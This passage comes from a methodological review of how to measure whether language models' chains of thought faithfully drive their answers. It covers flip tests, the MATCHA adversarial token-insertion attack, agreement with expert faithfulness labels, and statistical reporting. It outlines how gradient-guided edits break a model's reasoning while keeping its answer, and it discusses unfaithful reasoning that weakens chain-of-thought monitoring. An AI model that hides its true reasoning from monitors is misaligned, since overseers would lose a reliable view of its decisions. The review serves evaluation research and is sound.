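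A direct test would compare the questions on which the chain changed the model's answer with those on which it didn't. Tutek and colleagues released their add-mistake data, so many of the chains needed may already exist. An evaluator could rate them with the same judge and calculate FR(3) separately for each group. If the selection lowers the flip rate, the first group should have a higher FR(3). To avoid false flips when a question is altered, the model should write a chain before both the original answer and the new one.

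### When the answer stays but the reasoning breaks

A flip test checks only the answer, so it misses cases where an edit spoils the reasoning but leaves the answer unchanged. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MATCHA, a method for finding such cases by altering questions in small ways that should not change their meaning.

1. The tested model gives its answer first and then writes a chain of thought to explain it. The researchers continue only with questions it answers correctly.
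2. They insert random tokens into the question, equal to 20% of its length.
3. Using the model's gradients, they replace some of the inserted tokens with ones that should change the reasoning as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. They repeat this for up to five rounds.
4. A language model checks each replacement and rejects it if the question's meaning has changed.
5. The tested model answers the altered question and explains its answer. The attack succeeds if the answer is still correct but GPT-3.5-turbo judges the reasoning to be wrong.

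In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After the researchers inserted meaningless tokens, DeepSeek-R1-7B still answered 16. However, its explanation counted one inserted fragment as a fourth person with 2 balloons and reached 18, followed by a note that this didn't match the answer. A flip test would record no change and, because the insertions should have a strength of 0, would count the result as a success for robust self-consistency.

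The table shows what happened to questions that each model had originally answered correctly, averaged over two sets of arithmetic problems and StrategyQA.

| Model | Answer becomes wrong (%) | Answer stays right, reasoning wrong (%) | Both stay right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 30.2 | 13.7 | 56.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1 | 11.9 | 46.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 50.1 | 11.3 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 46.7 | 11.1 | 42.2 |
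| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 3.7 | 54.1 |

A flip test would detect the first outcome but not the second. Another version of the attack leaves the words unchanged and slightly shifts their embeddings. Its average success rates ranged from 5.8% to 15.2%.

Jiang and colleagues say that models "frequently" keep the correct answer while their reasoning fails, which seems too strong for rates of 4% to 15%. Much of the effect comes from adding noise of any kind. On GSM8K, random insertions alone succeeded against Llama-3-8B 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method. GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged the reasoning, matched human annotations only about 80% of the time, so some of the successes may be judging errors.

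In this experiment the model answers before it explains, so its explanation can't influence the answer. MATCHA therefore shows that a stable answer can come with a broken explanation, but not that models ignore reasoning they write first. It still suggests a useful addition to the strength-matched comparison. Le and colleagues already had the models write new chains for altered questions, so an evaluator could check the chains as well as the answers, to see whether they still make the original argument after a negligible edit.

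### Do flips agree with human labels of faithfulness?

If one type of perturbation matched independent judgments of faithfulness much better than the other, that would be a reason to trust it more. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models. Two experts independently labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded any chains they couldn't agree on. The researchers then compared the labels with the results of 11 automatic tests, including the add-mistake test, which treats an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness.

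The table gives the kappa between the add-mistake test and the experts' labels.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedical questions) | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.06 | −0.15 |

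The average kappa is about 0.20, so the test is a poor guide to whether an expert would call a particular chain faithful. Shen and colleagues also tested a harmless change to the input, shuffling the answer options, and its average kappa was only 0.04. Shuffling is just one kind of input perturbation, so this result doesn't show that altered questions are generally worse than altered chains at predicting expert judgments.

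Agreement on the add-mistake test was highest for algebra, with an average kappa of 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that mistakes are informative only when they affect a step that the answer depends on, which happens more often in mathematics. Many of the inserted mistakes may also have been too weak to justify a new answer. An evaluator could rate the strength of each mistake and recalculate kappa using only the strong ones. A large increase would suggest that weak mistakes caused much of the disagreement.

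The labels are also an imperfect standard, because the experts could see only the text. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and arguments that favoured the chosen answer. In one chain, the model traces "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it was never an abbreviation. The experts labelled this chain unfaithful because they thought its conclusion overturned the earlier steps without explanation. That may be a fair criticism of the writing, but it doesn't show how the model chose its answer.

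So low agreement could mean that the add-mistake test is inaccurate, that the labels are inaccurate, or that the two measure different things. These labels can't show which type of perturbation better measures a model's reasoning.

### Two readings of the main result

The higher flip rates for altered questions could mean that models rely more on the question than on their written reasoning. When the two disagree, the chain would then have little effect on the answer. This would be a finding about the models, and it would worry anyone who monitors their chains of thought.

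Alternatively, the same strength rating may mean different things for question edits and chain edits. A strong question edit usually removes all the support for the original answer, while a strong chain edit leaves the question intact. A model that gave equal weight to both texts would therefore change its answer less often after chain edits. The judge's rating errors could add to the difference, but they are unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

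The results at strength 0 do not show which of these readings is correct. A model that reads a barely altered chain still has its original argument, and often the original answer too, so it would rarely flip even if it simply copied the chain's conclusion. The higher FR(0) for altered questions is therefore not evidence that models pay more attention to the question.

The missing test in the first table would help distinguish the two readings. The evaluator would give the model a strongly altered question with its original chain, so the chain would support the old answer and the question would support a new one. For LLaMA-8B on ARC-Challenge, a flip rate that stayed near 84% would favour the first reading, because the model would be following the question even against its own reasoning. A fall to around 30% would favour the second, because an intact chain would then preserve the original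 answer about as well as an intact question does.

Another test would check the ratings directly by having people read each strongly altered chain with the answer options but without the question, and pick the option the chain supports. For each strongly altered question, they would apply the original argument and pick the option it leads to. If they picked a new option about equally often in both cases, a rating of 3 would mean much the same thing for chains and questions, and the second reading would depend entirely on the support left in the question. If they picked a new option less often for chains, the chain edits were weaker than rated.

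Both readings could be partly right, and how much each explains may depend on how well the model can answer without a chain of thought. LLaMA-3B did no better than guessing on Sports without one, and with one it followed almost every strong edit to its reasoning. We would expect this if the model relies on the chain when it can't answer from the question alone, but a single combination of model and task is weak evidence.

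Any answer from the existing data would also apply only to models from 2023 and 2024, before extensive training in reasoning became common. Newer reasoning models often correct mistakes planted in their chain of thought. To tell whether a model corrected the mistake or ignored the chain of thought, an evaluator would need to let the model keep writing after the mistake and examine what it wrote.

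## How should an evaluation control and report perturbation strength?

A flip rate is easier to interpret if the evaluator also reports how many edits were made at each strength. The evaluator can do this in seven steps.

1. Write down what each edit should do to the answer.
2. Generate edits at every strength, for both the question and the chain of thought.
3. Rate the edits before looking at the tested model's answers.
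4. Have several people rate a sample.
5. Balance the four strengths, by sampling or by weighting.
6. Measure how often answers change when the text has no meaningful change.
7. Report FR(*s*) for each strength, with counts and confidence intervals.

Several studies from 2026 show how individual steps work in practice, although most of them test something other than self-consistency.

### Predicting the answer

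For each edit, the evaluator records a prediction, which is the option that the original argument supports after the edit. For the saltwater question, the prediction is 1,000 grams if the water changes to 975 grams, and it stays at 1,025 grams after a paraphrase. If the water changes to 500 grams, there is no prediction. The evaluator can then report the share of flips that went to the predicted option, which FR(3) alone doesn't show.

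The prediction should follow the tested model's own argument, even if that argument is wrong. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) add typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other surface changes to existing benchmarks. They count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. This standard suits a test of accuracy but could mislabel edits in a flip test. For example, doubling the iron nails leaves the correct answer unchanged but can still overturn a model's mistaken argument.

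*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. A language model alters each valid step to make it invalid. If the translation is faithful, the original step should be provable and the altered one should be false. A system that turns every step into something provable does well on the originals but fails on the altered steps, because it has silently corrected their errors. The benchmark therefore needs both kinds of step, and a flip test needs both FR(0) and FR(3) for the same reason.

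### Generating the edits

Le and colleagues found that prompting a model only for a mistake produces few strong chain edits. The evaluator could instead give the writing model the whole chain and the answer options, and ask for a particular result. The request might be to reword every step for strength 0, to remove a premise that the answer needs for strength 2, and to make the argument lead to a named option for strength 3. Writing models don't always follow the request, so it helps to generate more edits than needed and sort them by their ratings.

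Edits with the same rating can still have different effects. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite MMLU questions in two ways that should preserve the meaning. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the accuracy of 23 models by 7.72 percentage points on average, while rearranging the sentences lowered it by 1.64. If an evaluator replaced words in the questions but rearranged sentences in the chains, the questions might have a higher FR(0) because of this choice alone. An evaluation should therefore use a similar mix of edits for both types of text at each strength.

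Some of the synonyms' effect may come from edits that weren't harmless. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The first is the standard name of Maslow's theory, and a model that knows the name may not recognise the second.

Studies can also use the same word for different edits, since one group's typos may be more frequent or more severe than another's. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a software library of 68 named transformations designed to reduce this problem. Those that don't call a language model always produce the same output from the same text, settings and random seed. The order of edits also matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but the reverse order gives "Helloworld". A report should therefore name the software version, the settings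 and the order of edits.

### Rating what the edit did

An evaluator who knows that a supposedly strong edit failed to change the answer may be tempted to lower the edit's strength rating, which would raise FR(3) without any change in the tested model. To prevent this, the evaluator should choose the judge, its prompt and the rules for excluding edits using a separate set of questions, then rate all the test edits before running the tested model.

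Eftekharizadeh (2026) applies this discipline in *What Would Falsify It?*, which studies models' internal states to test whether a model's explanation of its answer uses a hint that influenced the answer. Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods and success criterion on separate questions, then analysed each test set once. One of the four models, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion on one measure, but a check on the size of the edits cast doubt on the result. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the doubt instead of changing the criterion.

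The check was necessary because the intended size of an internal edit can differ from its actual size. One of the interventions erases the part of the model's internal state *h* that lies along a direction *v*:

$$h \;\to\; h - (h \cdot v)\,v, \qquad \text{size of edit} = |h \cdot v|$$

Erasing different directions can change a state by different amounts, even though every direction has a length of 1. If the state is (3, 4), erasing along (1, 0) removes 3 units, erasing along (0, 1) removes 4, and erasing along (0.8, −0.6) removes nothing. For Llama-3.2-1B, the direction associated with the hint and the control directions produced edits of different sizes, so the larger effect could have come from a larger edit and not from the hint.

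Text edits have the same gap between what the evaluator requests and what happens. An instruction to insert one mistake controls the number of mistakes but not how much damage that mistake does, so each finished edit needs its own rating.

### Checking a sample with people

The three studies that altered text on purpose and then checked the results found quite different rates of success.

| Study | What the edits should do | Edits that did so, according to a model judge | Further check |
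|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Keep the correct answer | 99.8% of 2,400 | Three experts labelled 35 items for each benchmark and type of edit, and agreed with the judge on 94.0% |
| Cornish and colleagues | Make a valid step invalid | 97.8% of 12,784 | Four annotators labelled 219 items and agreed with one judge on 95.9% |
| Tran | Keep the meaning | 67% on average | Edit distance, to confirm that the text had changed |

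The 99.8% figure is probably too optimistic. The judge flagged only five edits, all of which damaged important words or symbols, for example by splitting "greater than". If it flagged 0.2% of edits but disagreed with the experts on 6%, the experts must have flagged about 6%, assuming their sample resembled the rest. Typos lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.3 points and of GPT-5 by 9.3 points, and questions that no longer had a clear answer could account for a good part of such drops.

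Tran's average of 67% combines groups of transformations with very different results. The judge found that formatting changes, equivalent spellings and symbols, and padding around the text always preserved the meaning, but word-level changes such as typos did so only 74% of the time. As a control, Tran included transformations that do change the content, and the judge accepted only 15% of those. The check also exposed two faults in the software. But it used only six input texts, so it provides little evidence about any single transformation. The judge also made at least one doubtful decision when it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems to be a different question.

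To test whether bad edits affected their conclusions, Cornish and colleagues also recalculated their main score, which runs from 0 to 1, without the edits the judges had rejected. No system's score changed by more than 0.01 on any dataset. The check is useful, but its result is unsurprising because they excluded only about 2% of the edits, and unaltered steps make up half of the score. Removing doubtful edits could affect FR(3) for chains more, because a judge's errors may make up a larger share of the few items rated 3.

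For a strength-matched test, people should check each strength separately for questions and chains. Checking 35 items in each of the eight groups would require 280 ratings per person. The check would still be rough, since three errors in a group of 35 would give a 95% interval of about 3% to 22% for the error rate. The sample should include items that the judge rated 2, because some may be strong edits that it missed.

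### Weighting the strengths

Le and colleagues recommend that future studies use equal numbers of edits at each strength. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can standardise the flip rate, which means averaging FR(*s*) with weights *w*<sub>s</sub> that are the same for both types of edit:

$$\text{standardised flip rate} = \sum_{s=0}^{3} w_s \times \text{FR}(s), \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{3} w_s = 1$$

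In the earlier invented example, the pooled rates put the two types of edit in the wrong order because the question edits were mostly weak and the chain edits mostly strong. Giving each strength a weight of 1/4 corrects the order.

| | FR(0) | FR(1) | FR(2) | FR(3) | Pooled flip rate | Standardised flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question edits | 10% | 20% | 50% | 85% | 28.5% | 41.25% |
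| Chain edits | 5% | 15% | 40% | 80% | 47.5% | 35% |

Any other fixed weights would also put the question edits first, because their flip rate is higher in every column. The choice of weights can change the ranking when each type of edit has the higher rate in some columns. For example, one type might have flip rates of 20%, 30%, 45% and 60%, and another 5%, 15%, 50% and 90%. With equal weights, the second has the higher average, 40% against 38.75%. With weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the first is higher, 32% against 25.5%. In such cases, the evaluator should report the separate rates and not name an overall winner.

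Equal weights are also a poor choice when one strength has few edits. With 20 strong edits, three extra flips raise FR(3) by 15 points and the standardised rate by almost 4. If the aim is to predict behaviour in use, the weights should reflect the changes users will make, which may be mostly typos and rewordings.

A standardised rate measures sensitivity, not self-consistency. With equal weights, a 20-point rise in either FR(0) (more unjustified flips) or FR(3) (more justified flips) adds 5 points to the rate, so the evaluator still needs to report FR(0) and FR(3) separately.

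### Measuring flips without a meaningful change

Some answers change even when the question doesn't, because many systems choose their words partly at random. Running the unaltered item several times shows how often this happens. Romanou and colleagues ran each item only once, so they could not separate random variation from the effect of their edits, and they treat their estimate of that effect as an upper bound.

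Random variation matters less in Le and colleagues' main test, which takes the option letter with the highest probability. Repeating a question should almost always give the same letter, so random variation can't explain why FR(0) for altered questions often exceeded 20%. Checked paraphrases would be a better baseline for this test. If paraphrases also flipped about 20% of answers, the models would probably be sensitive to any rewording. If they flipped 5%, the evaluator should look for edits rated 0 that deserved a higher rating.

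The choice of paraphrase also matters. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5. Kostić and colleagues' synonyms had a larger effect on most models, likely in part because they also replaced words in the answer options. An evaluator should publish examples of the paraphrases and use the same kind for every model.

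These accuracy figures are not flip rates, because an edit can correct some answers while spoiling others. When Tran replaced words with ones that people often confuse, such as "their" with "there", accuracy hardly changed, but about fifty answers changed on each model. McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues use to compare accuracy before and after an edit, would also miss this. If *b* answers go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the test statistic is

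$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If 25 answers change in each direction, the statistic is 0, although 50 answers have changed. A baseline for a flip test should count every changed answer, including changes from one wrong option to another.

Eftekharizadeh's study shows how much a baseline can change the apparent effect. Each question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Without that sentence, the models chose the same option about 22% of the time. The sentence raised this rate by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, so the raw rate with the sentence would have overstated its effect by about 22 points.

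### Counts and confidence intervals

A flip rate of 30% means much less if it comes from 20 edits than from 230. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the difference, and it works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. For an observed rate *p* from *n* independent edits, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

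| Flips | Edits | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 69 | 230 | 30% | 24% to 36% |

With 20 edits, the evaluator can't tell whether the model ignores five strong edits in six or responds to half of them.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of strong chain edits makes FR(3) less precise. They argue that this doesn't affect their general conclusions because the same patterns appear across 16 combinations of model and dataset. That argument is reasonable for the finding that altered questions usually flip more answers, but it doesn't support a detailed ranking of models. With about 4.7 altered chains per question, 230 questions would give roughly 1,080 chains, and fewer than 108 of them would be strong for most models. With 100 strong chains per model and flip rates of 30% to 40%, the difference between two models has a margin of error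 of about 13 points. On ARC-Challenge, the overall scores of Mistral, Phi-3 and LLaMA-8B for altered chains are within 12 points of one another, so their order is uncertain, but LLaMA-3B is clearly ahead.

### Several chains from one question

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every altered chain as independent. Chains from the same question share its subject, its answer options and most of their reasoning. If the model is very sure of its answer, it may keep that answer after every edit. Four altered chains from one question therefore provide less information than one from each of four questions.

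As with repeated ratings from one judge, the loss depends on correlation, in this case the correlation ρ between flips from the same question. With *m* edits per question, *n* edits give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, 100 strong chains from 25 questions would give about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval for a flip rate of 30% would widen from 22–40% to 18–45%.

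An evaluator can allow for this without estimating the correlation, by using a bootstrap that resamples whole questions.

1. Draw 230 questions at random from the original 230, allowing repeats.
2. Each time a question comes up, include its altered question and all its altered chains, with their ratings and answers.
3. Calculate FR(*s*) for both types of edit, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

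Keeping each question's results for both types of edit together when resampling preserves any tendency for the same answers to flip under both, which gives a more accurate interval for the difference. Eftekharizadeh does this, resampling questions 10,000 times and recalculating the real and control effects together each time. Romanou and colleagues resample their six benchmarks instead of individual questions, which estimates how much the results might vary with a different choice of benchmarks, though six is a small sample for this.

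The bootstrap understates uncertainty when flips are rare, as they are for altered chains at strength 0. If none of 20 edits changes the answer, every resample has a flip rate of 0%, and the bootstrap interval has no width. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 0 to 16%. For small groups, the evaluator should therefore report the number of flips, edits and questions, and use a Wilson interval with *n* reduced to allow for the correlation.
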